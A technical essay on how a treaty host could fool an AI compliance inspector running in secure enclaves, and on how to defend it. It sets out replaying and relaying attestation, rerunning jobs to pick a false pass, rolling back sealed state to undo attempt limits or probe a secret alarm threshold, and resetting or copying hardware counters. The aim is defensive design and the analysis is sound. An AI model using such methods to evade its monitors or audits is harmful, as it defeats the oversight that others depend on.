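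A host can still pass off an old verdict as new if the nonce and the verdict are covered by separate signatures. Suppose an enclave key signs the verdicts, as in Duddu and He's system, and the inspector has been running with the same key since March. In June the host requests a new hardware report on that key with the June nonce, and sends it with the verdict from March. Both signatures are genuine and the key links them, but the verdict is three months old.

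The inspector can prevent this by signing the nonce together with the verdict. Bicakci's design has the same effect, because the enclave's signature on the scores also covers the hardware report that contains the nonce. If one launch handles a batch of proposals, all their results share that nonce, and only the timestamps distinguish older results from newer ones.

### ManaTEE's nonce field

ManaTEE is an open-source framework, begun at TikTok, for evaluating private AI models inside enclaves. Its documentation is inconsistent about what the report's nonce field, eat_nonce, contains. In the project's guide, *Trusted LLM Model Evaluation Example*, the field holds the hash of the output file. In *ManaTEE*, a post on TikTok's developer blog, Sun and Choi list a nonce "to guarantee freshness" among the items that the enclave includes with the signed results, but later describe eat_nonce as a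 hash of the AI model.

If the guide is right, a user can hash the output file, compare the result with the report and conclude that the measured program produced exactly that file on genuine hardware. This check rules out edited results, but it cannot show when the program ran. The enclave computes the hash from its own output, so the hash need not depend on anything that was unavailable in March. An inspector whose output file contained only the word "compliant" would produce the same hash every month. A host that knew the verdict could predict that hash exactly, whereas the IETF's token standard requires 64 bits of unpredictability.

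The fix looks simple. The evaluation script, which the two parties already agree on, could write the verifying party's nonce into the output file before the enclave hashes it, so that the single field would cover both the result and the nonce. The token standard also allows the nonce field to hold a list of values, so a report could include the output hash and a true nonce side by side.

### Relaying a challenge to another machine

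A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) lists freshness, which prevents replay, separately from the link between a machine's identity and its code, which prevents relay. It models both goals in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks.

Suppose the verifying party wants to send secret test questions to the inspector but unknowingly connects to an ordinary server under the host's control. It sends a nonce, which the server forwards to a genuine inspector on another machine. The server then passes back the valid report it receives. The verifying party finds its nonce in the report, accepts the connection and sends its questions. The server can now read them and forward them to the inspector so that the answers look normal. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) uses this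 kind of attack to argue that a nonce in the report is not enough.

Relay does less damage when the inspector only reads logs that the host already has, because the signed report contains the verdict and it makes little difference which genuine inspector produced it. Relay matters when the verifying party sends secrets, such as test questions, because a host that reads them first can prepare for them. It also matters when the inspection concerns a particular machine, because the host can send the challenge to a clean machine instead.

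Adding the server's public key to the report helps, because an impostor cannot complete the connection without the matching private key, but this protection ends if the private key leaks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested this case for attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They examined seven ways of linking a report to a connection during setup, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of the two. Using ProVerif, another protocol checker, they found relay attacks on all seven.

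Developers have taken the results seriously. One of the flaws, in the Cocos AI system, has a severity rating of 7.5 out of 10 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A proposed standard for attested TLS was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the company Privasys moved two of its software libraries to a different method.

The attacks assume that the enclave's private TLS key has leaked. This can happen even on sound hardware, because software inside the enclave usually generates the key and may do it badly. One cause Sardar and colleagues mention is a random number generator that starts from a copied or restored state. If the inspector also signed its verdicts with the leaked key, the host could forge a verdict without relaying anything.

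Sardar proposes to fix this by requesting the report after the TLS connection is in place. Both ends of the connection share secrets that nobody else has, and each can derive the same value, E, from these secrets and the nonce. The enclave puts H(public key ‖ E) in its report, and the verifying party computes the same hash from its own copy of E. A server in the middle has separate connections to the verifying party and the inspector, with different secrets. The hash in the inspector's report therefore doesn't match, and the verifying party rejects the report.

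*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each TLS connection. At the start of a connection, the server sends a temporary public value, and it needs the matching private value to read the traffic. The system attests that the public value came from inside the enclave and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. Stealing the server's long-term key would therefore not be enough to read a new connection. In several older designs, the attestation report covers a reusable key, so a thief can use a stolen key for as long as the verifying party accepts it.

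The verifying party can also restrict which machines may answer. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its chips. The verifying party compares the certificate with the identifier in the attestation evidence and rejects reports from unregistered machines. This check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Sakurai assumes that the organisation is trustworthy, but a treaty host is not, so the two states would need to draw up the list of registered chips together, probably while inspecting the hardware.

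### Why one nonce can serve a hundred runs

Suppose the June inspection gets all of this right. The nonce is random, the inspector reads it before the logs, one signature covers every item, and the report comes from an approved machine. The verifying party can then reason as follows:

1. The host did not know the nonce before the verifying party sent it at time t₀.
2. The inspector needed the nonce to start, so the run began after t₀.
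3. The signed report arrived at time t₁, so the run ended before t₁.
4. At least one run between t₀ and t₁ therefore ended in "compliant".

The verifying party cannot conclude from a fresh report that the job ran only once. A nonce is a string of bytes, and reading it does not use it up, so the host can give the same nonce and logs to a hundred inspectors, all with the expected measurement. If 99 return "not compliant" and one returns "compliant", all hundred reports are genuine and fresh, and the host can forward only the "compliant" one.

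Rejecting repeated nonces does not stop a host from running the job many times with the same nonce and sending only a report that clears it. The verifying party wants to know that every run after the challenge cleared the host, but the one report it receives shows only that some run did. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a violator, a hundred independent runs give the violator a 99.4% chance of at least one fresh false pass.

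The formal analyses of attested connections do not address how many times a job is run. *PRA-TLS* has four security goals and Sardar and colleagues have three, but a protocol could meet them all while the host threw away 99 verdicts. Sun and Choi say that users need to know that results were not "cherry-picked", but neither an output hash nor a nonce can establish this. Preventing cherry-picking requires further measures, such as SinClave, which lets the verifying party recognise a single enclave launch. The nonce could also be used as the model's random seed, so that repeated runs tend to agree.

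A short expiry time limits the number of runs only to some extent. If the nonce is valid for a time W, each run takes a time T and the host can run m inspectors at once, the number of runs it can complete is at most

N = m × ⌊W/T⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a 24-hour limit and a 15-hour inspection, each inspector can finish only one run, but a host with a hundred inspectors still gets a hundred verdicts. If faster hardware cuts the inspection to one hour, ten inspectors are enough for 240. The verifying party cannot make W much shorter than an honest run on slow hardware, and a host with faster machines can use the spare time for reruns. A list of approved chips would limit how many machines the host can use, but each machine may be able to run several inspectors at once.

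## Rollback: restoring the inspector's earlier state

A host can give one nonce to a hundred runs because no run keeps a record of the others. An inspector could guard against this by recording its jobs and refusing to judge the same logs again. An enclave loses its working memory at every restart, so the record has to be kept in a sealed file on the host's disk. In a rollback, the host replaces that file with an older copy, and the inspector continues as if the later jobs had never happened.

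### How a sealed file can be genuine and out of date

Sealing uses authenticated encryption, which hides the contents of a file and adds a tag that exposes any change. Let sⱼ be the inspector's state after j jobs and K its sealing key. The file on disk is then

cⱼ = Enc(K, sⱼ)

After a restart, the inspector derives K again, checks the tag and decrypts the file. K has to be the same every time for the inspector to read its own files, so the older c₂ passes the check just as c₇ does. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) calls such a state "authentic yet stale". Writing the date into the file would not help, because a file dated March would also be correct if the inspector had done nothing since March.

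*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) discusses a simple fix in which the enclave keeps a hash of its newest file in protected memory and checks the file against that hash when loading it. This fails because the enclave needs the file after a restart, and the restart erases the hash.

A rollback of the March inspection takes five steps:

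1. The inspector starts in state s₀ and seals it as c₀. The host copies the file.
2. The host delivers the March logs, i₁. The inspector reaches a verdict, moves to state s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and seals c₁.
3. The host cuts the power, which erases the protected memory.
4. The host restarts the inspector and supplies c₀. The tag is valid, so the inspector resumes from s₀.
5. The host delivers a new input, i₂, which may be the same logs or an edited version. The inspector ends in f(s₀, i₂), with no trace of i₁.

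The host can also keep c₁ and return to it later. By swapping files between restarts, it can maintain two histories on a single enclave, one for the verifying party and one for private trials. Brandenburger and colleagues call this a forking attack.

### What a host would want to erase

An inspector might keep several kinds of record that a dishonest host would like to remove:

- A query budget. Suppose the verifying party has loaded a secret alarm threshold into the inspector, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 hours of unexplained computing. Each set of logs gets only a pass or a fail. With three submissions, a host that halves the range each time is left with 128 possible values. If it can restore the unspent budget, it finds the exact threshold in ten submissions and can then tailor its real logs to stay below it.
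- A count of failed appeals. The agreement may let a host dispute a verdict twice before human inspectors visit. A host that restores the count never reaches the visit.
- Suspicions from earlier visits. The March logs may contain a gap that is harmless alone but damning if it recurs in April. Without its March note, the inspector treats the April gap as the first.
- A list of used nonces. If the inspector accepts each signed request from the verifying party only once, an older list makes a used request acceptable again.

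Rollback can also erase the evidence itself. *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for privately checking whether a database contains an item, describes a server that lets its enclave receive an item and issue a proof for it, then restores the state from before the item arrived. The design assumes that a separate mechanism prevents this.

### How three attempts become unlimited

Suppose the two states allow three attempts at each monthly inspection, to cover crashes and honest disputes. Each run has a 5% chance of clearing a violator, so three attempts give the violator about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of passing at least once. The inspector enforces the limit with a sealed number n that starts at 0. It adds one to n before it opens the logs, and it will not run once n has reached 3.

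The host copies the file while n is 0. The first run fails, and the inspector seals n = 1. The host deletes that file, puts back the copy with n = 0 and runs the inspector again. The host can repeat this until a run clears it, so the limit has no effect. Increasing n before the run makes no difference, because restoring the copy also resets n to 0.

The false count can mislead the verifying party more than no count would. If the signed report includes the attempt number, the report for the successful run will show "attempt 1 of 3", even if that run was the fifty-eighth. The verifying party would then trust a pass selected from many runs as much as a pass from a single honest run.

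### What state continuity requires

State continuity is the property that a rollback breaks. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery design for groups of enclaves that must agree on shared data, reports that enclave platforms still do not guarantee it. Strackx and Piessens, in their 2016 system Ariadne, divide it into three requirements:

- No stale state. The host cannot pass off an old state as the current one.
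- No switching of an accepted input. Once the program has accepted an input, it either moves forward with that input or does not move forward at all.
- No permanent lock-out. A crash or power failure at any moment must leave the program able to continue.

The ban on switching inputs covers an attack that doesn't require restoring an old file. The host delivers the March logs, watches the result and cuts the power before the inspector saves its new state. The file on disk is still the latest one, but it has no record of the March logs, so the host can deliver edited logs instead. An inspector that meets the second requirement records the logs it accepted before it produces a result, and returns to them after the crash.

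Even this may be too weak for an AI inspector. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that recovery schemes of this kind work only for deterministic operations, which give the same output when repeated. A language model that samples its words can return a different verdict. A host could therefore read an unwelcome verdict, cut the power before the inspector saved it and let the recovery procedure produce another, even though the inspector used the latest state and the accepted input. One way to prevent this is to save the verdict before releasing it, so that a host that forces a repeat doesn't know which verdict it is discarding.

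*Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition that also covers programs with several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Suppose the host submits two jobs at once when the inspector has one attempt left. If both threads read the count before either increases it, both jobs go ahead, even though the host has not restarted the inspector or supplied an old file. Jangid and colleagues used the protocol checker Tamarin to examine three open-source SGX applications and found a flaw in each. Hyperledger Sawtooth mishandled a monotonic counter, which shows that adding a counter is not enough if the program uses it wrongly. SGXEnabledAccess mishandled variables shared between threads, and BI-SGX mishandled sealed data. The researchers also used Tamarin to prove that corrected versions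 no longer had the flaws.

### Why an enclave cannot do this alone

An enclave with no trustworthy memory outside the host's control cannot both recover from every crash and rule out rollback. To see why, compare two histories:

- In an honest crash, the inspector seals c₀ and the power fails before it does any work. The host restarts it and supplies c₀, which is the latest file.
- In a rollback, the inspector seals c₀, judges the March logs and seals c₁. The host cuts the power, restarts it and supplies c₀.

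When the inspector restarts, it has the same code, key and valid file in both histories. The only evidence of the March job was in the memory that the power cut erased and in the file that the host is withholding. Any rule for resuming must therefore give the same result in both histories. Resuming lets the rollback succeed, while not resuming means that an ordinary power failure locks the inspector out permanently.

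A random decision doesn't help either. If the inspector resumed half the time, the host could restart it until it resumed, because the inspector would have no record of its earlier refusals.

That leaves the designers two options. They can give the inspector a memory that the host cannot rewind, such as a hardware counter, a set of other machines or the verifying party's own records. Or they can give up recovery, keeping the record only in running memory and requiring the verifying party to approve a new inspector after every power cut. Giving up recovery is less drastic for a monthly inspection than for a bank, but the host can still stop the inspector whenever it likes and call it a power failure. Neither option prevents cloning. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) found that some designs whose counters protect them from rollback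 are still vulnerable to cloning.

Banning all rollback would also be inconvenient, because both countries may want to return to the last good copy if a faulty update damages the inspector's records. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* argues for restoring old state securely and leaving a record that others can audit.

### Files, disks, memory and old software

The host can restore old data at four levels, and protection at one level does not carry over to the others.

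The host can roll back as little as one sealed file. If the inspector seals each record separately, the host can restore an earlier attempt count and leave everything else current. Encryption that ties each value to its name stops the host from moving a value to another record, but not from putting back an older value of the same record.

Software can link the thousands of files on a confidential virtual machine's disk through a tree of hashes to reveal any mismatch between them. To roll the disk back undetected, the host then has to restore all of it at once, which is no harder. *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this limitation in EdgelessDB, a database for enclaves. EdgelessDB binds each block of data to its place in a file, which prevents small substitutions, but it does not aim to stop somebody from rolling back the entire database.

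The memory of a running program is much better protected. Server enclaves are designed to stop the operating system from restoring its old contents. The chip also makes a new memory key at each launch, so a copy of the encrypted memory from one launch is useless in the next.

The host can also bring back an old version of the software. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) explains that a host might do this because the old version may have a known flaw and can still open the files it sealed. A verifying party that accepts only the current measurement will reject verdicts from the old inspector, but the host can run that inspector privately and use the flaw to extract a signing key from an old file. To make updates easier, SGX offers the option of basing the sealing key on who signed the program instead of on the exact code. This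 option increases the danger because the old version can then open the current files too.

Developers often neglect this on smartphones. For *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 software releases for 51 phone models. Trusted applications are small programs that run in a phone's protected environment and handle tasks such as fingerprint checks. Each can carry a version number, and a phone that records the highest number so far can refuse older versions. This works only if the manufacturer raises the number after fixing a flaw.

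The researchers used 37 publicly known flaws to identify 2,582 vulnerable copies. They found only 190 version number increases in the collection, of which 22 blocked a vulnerable copy. Even with the latest software they had collected, 29 of the 51 models would still load at least one vulnerable application. Of the five manufacturers, only Samsung used the protection, and it did so irregularly until its newer models. BeanPod, a widely used system, had no version number to raise.

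Raising the anti-rollback number can itself cause harm, because it suggests to attackers that the old version had a flaw. Samsung raised it for a video-protection application on the A10 phone but not on three other phones with the same code. The researchers then attacked one of those, the S10. Treaty partners that run inspectors at many sites would face the same risk if they retired a flawed version at one site before the rest.

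### Learning secrets from runs that never count

Secret Network is a blockchain whose contracts run inside SGX enclaves on many operators' computers. Its tokens were supposed to keep balances and transfer amounts secret. Jean-Louis and colleagues uncovered both without breaking SGX. The enclave ran any valid transaction without checking that the network had committed it, and it accepted old values from the encrypted database on the operator's disk. An operator could therefore try a transaction privately, see whether it succeeded, restore the database and try again.

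Suppose Alice's encrypted transaction sends a hidden amount T. An operator can find T as follows:

1. It replaces Alice's stored balance with zero.
2. It simulates a payment of some amount P from its own account to Alice.
3. It simulates Alice's transaction, which succeeds if P is at least T and fails otherwise.
4. It restores the earlier state and chooses a new P halfway through the remaining range.

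Amounts are 128-bit numbers, so 128 rounds are always enough. The operator needs a balance larger than T, which it can create by rollback. It moves all its tokens to a second account, restores the first account's old balance and moves the tokens back, which doubles its money. The extra tokens exist only in the operator's private simulation, which is enough for the attack. A similar search reveals the balance B of any account, because a simulated payment of P to that account fails once B + P reaches 2¹²⁸.

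The developers' documentation had listed transaction replay under "Theoretical Attacks". Jean-Louis and colleagues ran their attacks on local copies of the network and on its public test network. In a related attack on a token exchange, each round of the search took about 0.4 seconds. The developers responded by making the enclave check that a transaction had appeared on the blockchain. When the paper came out, the enclave did not check that the database was current, so an operator could still rewind it.

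*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) shows why a security analysis can miss this attack. It compares the real program with a reference version that runs entirely inside the enclave. In the reference version, a committed transfer reveals whether it succeeded and an uncommitted transfer changes nothing, so the leak and the lack of effects each look normal on their own. But no single reference run both reveals the outcome and leaves no effect, so the analysis catches the attack only when it requires the same run to account for both.

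If an inspected host reads a verdict and then restores the inspector's old file, it knows the result, but the inspector's record shows no inspection. Oasis, another blockchain that Jean-Louis and colleagues examined, offers a possible remedy. Its enclaves may run a transaction early, but they withhold the key to the results until the network has committed the transaction. An inspector could likewise keep its verdict encrypted until somebody outside the host's control has recorded the run.

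### Repeated random numbers and resettable security

A restored state can include the source of a program's random numbers, and much of cryptography fails when a random number repeats. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, tested this on ordinary virtual machines. They opened a browser, took a snapshot of the machine and its memory, and restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret value, from which a browser and a site derive their encryption keys. Either site could have used that value to decrypt intercepted traffic between the browser and the other site. Enough mouse movement after the restart prevented the problem by adding new randomness. The researchers also recovered the private signing key of a web server that had signed two messages with the same random number.

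Linux's random number generator had a similar weakness. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which it produced the same bits each time a virtual machine resumed from the same snapshot. Donenfeld, a Linux developer, describes a driver in Linux 5.18 that lets a virtual machine react as soon as it resumes. The driver depends on a notice from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. In an inspection, the hypervisor normally belongs to the host, which could withhold the notice.

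These attacks only partly apply to enclaves. Ristenpart and Yilek used snapshots that included memory, which protected hardware should stop a host from restoring. They doubted that their particular attacks would work if only the disk were restored. An inspector is still at risk if it saves its random number generator's state, or random values for later use, in a file. It can avoid this by drawing new randomness from the processor after each start, but then the host also gets a new chance at a favourable verdict each time it restores an earlier state.

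Cryptographers have a theory of parties that an adversary can rewind. A protocol has resettable security if it keeps its guarantees even when the adversary can return a party to an earlier state, with the same random numbers, and send it different messages. Many standard protocols do not. In one common way to prove knowledge of a secret number x without revealing it, the prover picks a random r and sends a value that fixes r but hides it. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers s = r + cx, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. A single answer reveals nothing about x, because r masks it. A verifier that can rewind the prover to the moment after it fixed r gets two answers:

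s₁ = r + c₁x and s₂ = r + c₂x, so x = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

The repair is to make r depend on the challenge. The verifier first sends a value that commits it to c without disclosing c, and the prover computes r from that value with a secret key. If the verifier rewinds the prover and commits to another challenge, r changes, and the two answers no longer combine to give x. Ristenpart and Yilek's related remedy mixes each random number with the message and other inputs through a keyed hash, so a repeated random number produces different results for different messages. They added this to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with little loss of speed.

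Resettable security can keep a signing key safe from a host that rewinds the inspector, but it cannot enforce a limit of three attempts. Even if each run reveals only its verdict, the host can collect any number of verdicts. To enforce the limit, the inspector would need a count of earlier runs, which a rollback removes.

### An inspector with no memory

If the host can falsify the inspector's memory so easily, it might be better for the inspector to have no memory. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) requires the model in its proposed Trusted Capable Model Environments to be stateless, meaning that it cannot learn or retain anything from the data it handles. In such an environment, parties that distrust each other agree on a model, a prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the model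 then works on their private data as a trusted third party. The operator could reset the model after each job or run it on hardware that cannot store state.

One of their examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores private user data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. The two agree on a model that reads the code and can answer only "YES" or "NO", where "YES" means a violation.

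A stateless inspector needs no rollback. Every job starts from s₀ and ends in f(s₀, i), so there is no older file to restore, and a crash loses only the unfinished job. Statelessness also protects the host's privacy. An inspector that kept notes from month to month would accumulate the host's secrets, and its April verdict could reveal something about the March logs.

Restoring the inspector's earlier state is difficult on current hardware. Shumailov and colleagues write that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 graphics processors have no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so operators have to isolate them and take burdensome measures such as switching them off and on. A treaty host has a good reason to do this properly, because its own data might otherwise remain on the processors.

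A stateless inspector effectively rolls itself back after every job, which is a drawback. It cannot enforce a query budget, count appeals, keep a record of a suspicious gap in the March logs or detect that it has judged the same logs before. Nine failures on the same logs ought to count against a host, even though Shumailov and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model cannot discriminate against a user because of earlier interactions.

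In their audit example, both the company and the regulator receive a notice if the answer is "YES", which is a partial safeguard. It works if a neutral party runs the machine, which is one of the arrangements they suggest. If the company runs it, the company can block the notice and try again, and the regulator receives nothing, just as it would after a clean audit.

An inspector that always gives the same verdict on the same logs and holds none of the verifying party's secrets can work without state, because the host would gain nothing by rerunning it. Brandenburger and colleagues' remark that services without state are "generally not very useful" is too harsh for such an inspector. If an inspector's verdicts vary, someone or something outside the host's control needs to keep a record of its earlier runs.

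## Monotonic counters in hardware

The smallest useful record of earlier runs is a monotonic counter, a single number stored in a chip. The host can read the number or add one to it, but has no command to lower it.

The inspector uses the counter to number its files. After each job it adds one to the counter and seals its state s together with the new value n:

cₙ = Enc(K, (sₙ, n))

After a restart, the inspector decrypts the file the host supplies and resumes only if the number in the file matches the counter. Suppose the host copies the file before the March inspection, when the counter is at 0, and supplies that copy after the inspection has raised the counter to 1. The copy still decrypts correctly, but its number is 0, so the inspector stops. An honest crash before any work would have left the counter at 0, so the inspector can distinguish it from this rollback, which it could not do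 without a counter.

### A crash between the file and the counter

The inspector has to update both the file on the disk and the counter in the chip, and it cannot do both at once. *Chimera* describes the choice of which to update first as a dilemma. Suppose the counter and the latest file both have the number 5.

Suppose the inspector increments the counter to 6 before sealing file 6, and the power fails between the two steps. The host now has only file 5, which the inspector must reject, so one badly timed power failure locks the inspector out permanently. The inspector can't make an exception for real crashes, because it would find the same mismatch if the host were hiding file 6.

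Suppose instead that the inspector saves its file before incrementing the counter. The host delivers the March logs, the inspector seals its result as file 6, and the host cuts the power before the counter advances. File 5 is still valid, so the host restarts from it and delivers edited logs, which produce a different file 6. The host can repeat this as often as it likes, then let the counter advance and continue from whichever file 6 it prefers. If the inspector also releases its verdict before the increment, the host can read every verdict before choosing.

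Accepting a file one number behind the counter would prevent the lockout, but it would also let the host undo the latest job at any time, and with monthly inspections that is the job a host would want to undo.

### Memoir's history of requests

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, a Microsoft Research system from 2011, replace the counter with a fingerprint of everything the program has ever received. The fingerprint starts at H₀ = 0, and each new request rₙ changes it to

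Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

The chip stores only the latest value, which took 20 bytes in their system. Applied to the March inspection, the method works as follows:

1. The host saves the current file and the March logs to disk, then gives both to the inspector.
2. The inspector checks that the fingerprint in the file matches the one in the chip.
3. It computes the new fingerprint from the old one and the logs, and writes it to the chip.
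4. It judges the logs, seals its new state with the new fingerprint and releases the verdict.

If the power fails after step 3, the host supplies the old file and the March logs again. The inspector hashes them together, gets the value stored in the chip and repeats the job. An honest host can therefore always recover if it kept the file and the logs. Edited logs would give a different hash and the inspector would reject them, so a dishonest host can only repeat the job it had already started.

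Like other recovery schemes that repeat a job, Memoir requires a deterministic program, so it would not suit an AI inspector whose verdicts vary on the same input. Memoir supplies any random numbers the program needs from a generator whose seed is part of the sealed state.

The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. If the inspector takes longer to write up a violation than to clear a host, the host can time the job and cut the power when it runs long. The host gains nothing by doing this, because the chip already has the new fingerprint.

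Parno and colleagues rejected an alternative in which the program first outputs an encrypted result and decrypts it only after the host commits to the job. The host could guess the result from its size or from how long the job took, and then decide whether to commit. Saving an inspector's encrypted verdict before revealing it has the same weakness, unless the inspector makes every encrypted verdict the same length and hides how long it worked.

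Writing to the chip for every request is slow and wears out its memory, so a second version of Memoir uses a register that does not wear out. Software can change this register only by hashing a new value into it, and a reboot resets it to zero. A routine copies the fingerprint to permanent memory before each shutdown, so the machine needs a backup battery to survive a power cut. If the host disconnects the battery, a marker in permanent memory reveals that the copy is missing, so the host cannot roll the program back, but the program is locked out. This version writes to permanent memory only twice per boot, and the researchers estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years.

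Rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request in the basic version and 59 milliseconds in the other. The team also wrote machine-checked proofs that both versions preserve state continuity.

### Ariadne and the one-bit limit

Ariadne, the 2016 system by Strackx and Piessens, uses a counter and saves the input instead of the result. The program seals its current state together with the new input, advances the counter and only then processes the input. If the power fails before the counter advances, the host has seen no result. If it fails afterwards, the valid file already contains the input that the program must process.

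A program that saves its state before incrementing the counter also has to invalidate files from abandoned attempts. Otherwise a host could stop the program after it saved the March logs in file 6 but before it incremented the counter, then restart it and do the same with edited logs. Both versions of file 6 would become valid when the counter reached 6. One solution is to renumber the current file at each restart and advance the counter past the abandoned number before accepting new logs.

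Ariadne changes one bit of protected memory per update, which is the theoretical minimum. If an update left that memory unchanged, a restarted program could not tell the old file from the new one.

Ordinary binary counting can flip several bits per increment. Going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, which flips three bits, and the average over a long count is about two. A Gray code orders the same patterns so that neighbours differ in only one bit, as in 000, 001, 011, 010, 110. This reduction matters for cheap devices whose memory wears out after relatively few writes. A balanced Gray code also spreads the flips evenly over the bits, so that no cell wears out long before the others.

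### Speed and wear

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs and many servers, has counters and a small permanent memory. At the time of Memoir, its specification required it to support at least one increment every five seconds and to provide at least 1,280 bytes of memory, good for about 100,000 writes. Parno and colleagues tested chips from three manufacturers and found that two enforced a wait of roughly four seconds between increments. The third had no such limit, so a program could drive its counter to the maximum much sooner.

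Intel offered a counter service for SGX enclaves. Replying to Sam5 in *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's developer forum, a company representative explained that the processor does not directly prevent rollback and that developers could use the counters of the Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel's chipsets. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured this service in *ROTE*, their paper on a system that keeps counters on other machines, and point out that the service stored its values outside the processor, in the flash chip that also holds the machine's start-up software. Intel has since discontinued the service.

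Newer PCs often have a flash chip with built-in replay-protected monotonic counters. The chip shares a secret key with the processor and uses it to sign its response when the processor requests a counter's value. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein et al., 2026) tested chips from three manufacturers. Phones and cars more often use a related design, the replay-protected memory block, which protects a small area of storage instead of a few counters.

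| Mechanism | Time per increment or write | Limit | Time to reach the limit at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | 30–68 ms, plus a wait of about 4 seconds on two of three chips | Not measured | Not measured |
| TPM permanent memory | 34–82 ms | About 100,000 writes | 1 to 2.3 hours |
| Intel's SGX service | 80–250 ms | About 1.05 million writes | 1 to 3 days |
| Replay-protected flash counter | Under 1 ms | Returns to zero after 4.3 billion increments | 4 to 6 weeks |

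The TPM figures are old, but *Chimera* still gives tens of milliseconds as typical for hardware counters in 2026. That delay is too long for a busy database but negligible for an inspection that takes hours.

An honest monthly inspection would not wear out a TPM's memory in practice, since at one write a month the memory would last more than 8,000 years. An inspector that answers 500 questions a month and records each one separately would wear it out in about 17 years. A dishonest host could wear it out on purpose by starting job after job. This would stop the inspector without producing a false pass, so the agreement needs a rule for replacing a worn-out counter.

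Phone makers have put counters in dedicated security chips to protect short passcodes. Apple's platform security guide describes the version in iPhones released since late 2020. For each passcode attempt, the chip first raises a counter, then checks whether the count has passed its maximum. If it has, the chip erases the secret needed to unlock the data. Otherwise it checks the passcode, and it resets the counter only if the passcode is right. Cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't recover the attempt, because the chip has already counted it.

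### What current servers provide

An AI inspector would probably run in a confidential virtual machine, on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. *CVM-Store* (2026), which describes a storage system for such machines, reports that they have no monotonic counters. The system relies instead on a trusted party outside the virtual machine, such as an SGX enclave on the same server or a remote service. The SGX enclave would also need a safe place to keep its state across restarts, because Intel's counter service is no longer available.

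To save time, *CVM-Store* groups writes into batches and reports each batch to the trusted party. After a crash, the host can roll the machine back to the last batch the trusted party confirmed. This loses at most one batch if the program waits for each confirmation, and up to two if it keeps working. An inspector using this system would have to withhold its verdict until the trusted party had confirmed the batch recording the job.

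Many cloud machines also have a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip. Programs use its counters the same way as the chip's, but these counters are only numbers in the software's state. If the virtual TPM saves that state on the host's disk, the host can restore an older copy and rewind every counter. If the virtual TPM starts empty at each boot, its counters don't survive a restart. If the cloud operator runs the virtual TPM outside the enclave, the inspector has to trust the operator, who in the treaty case is the host.

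The server's physical TPM is a better candidate, though the inspector can reach it only through the host's software. The inspector would have to authenticate the chip's responses and record which chip it used, since the host could otherwise connect a different one.

A physical counter also stays behind when a virtual machine moves to another server. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) handles this by sending the old value as an offset. If the old counter stood at 41 and the new one starts at 0, the program treats their sum as the current value. But the old server's counter is still at 41, so something must also stop the old copy of the virtual machine from running.

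Future hardware could include counters as standard. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* adds them to the trusted firmware of an open processor design and keeps its permanent records in a replay-protected memory block. The counters are tied to a program's name instead of its exact code, so they continue after an update. In tests, protecting state this way reduced speed by less than 1.5 percent. The design is for cars and small devices and has a separate check against clones, which the counters would not prevent.

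### Resets and copied flash memory

Matetic and colleagues found that a user could delete all of a machine's SGX counters by reinstalling Intel's SGX software or removing the BIOS battery. This is dangerous if a program assumes that a missing counter means it is running for the first time, and creates a new one at zero. An inspector that finds its counter missing should stop and wait for the verifying party, even though this lets the host disable the inspector at will.

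Replacing the contents of a chip can be as effective as resetting it. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge removed and copied the flash memory of an iPhone 5c, which held the count of wrong passcodes. After a few wrong guesses he restored the copy, which gave him the same number of guesses again. The parts were cheap, and he estimated that trying every four-digit passcode would take about 40 hours.

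Ten years later, Werling and colleagues did much the same to Windows PCs. These computers limit PIN guesses with a firmware TPM, which is TPM software running on a protected part of the processor. The TPM keeps its count of wrong guesses in an encrypted file on the flash chip. The researchers copied the flash memory of nine computers, entered a wrong PIN or otherwise changed the TPM's state, and then restored the old copy. Seven detected the rollback, including three Intel machines without replay-protected flash. The other two, both AMD desktops, accepted the old copy, which suggests they had no rollback protection.

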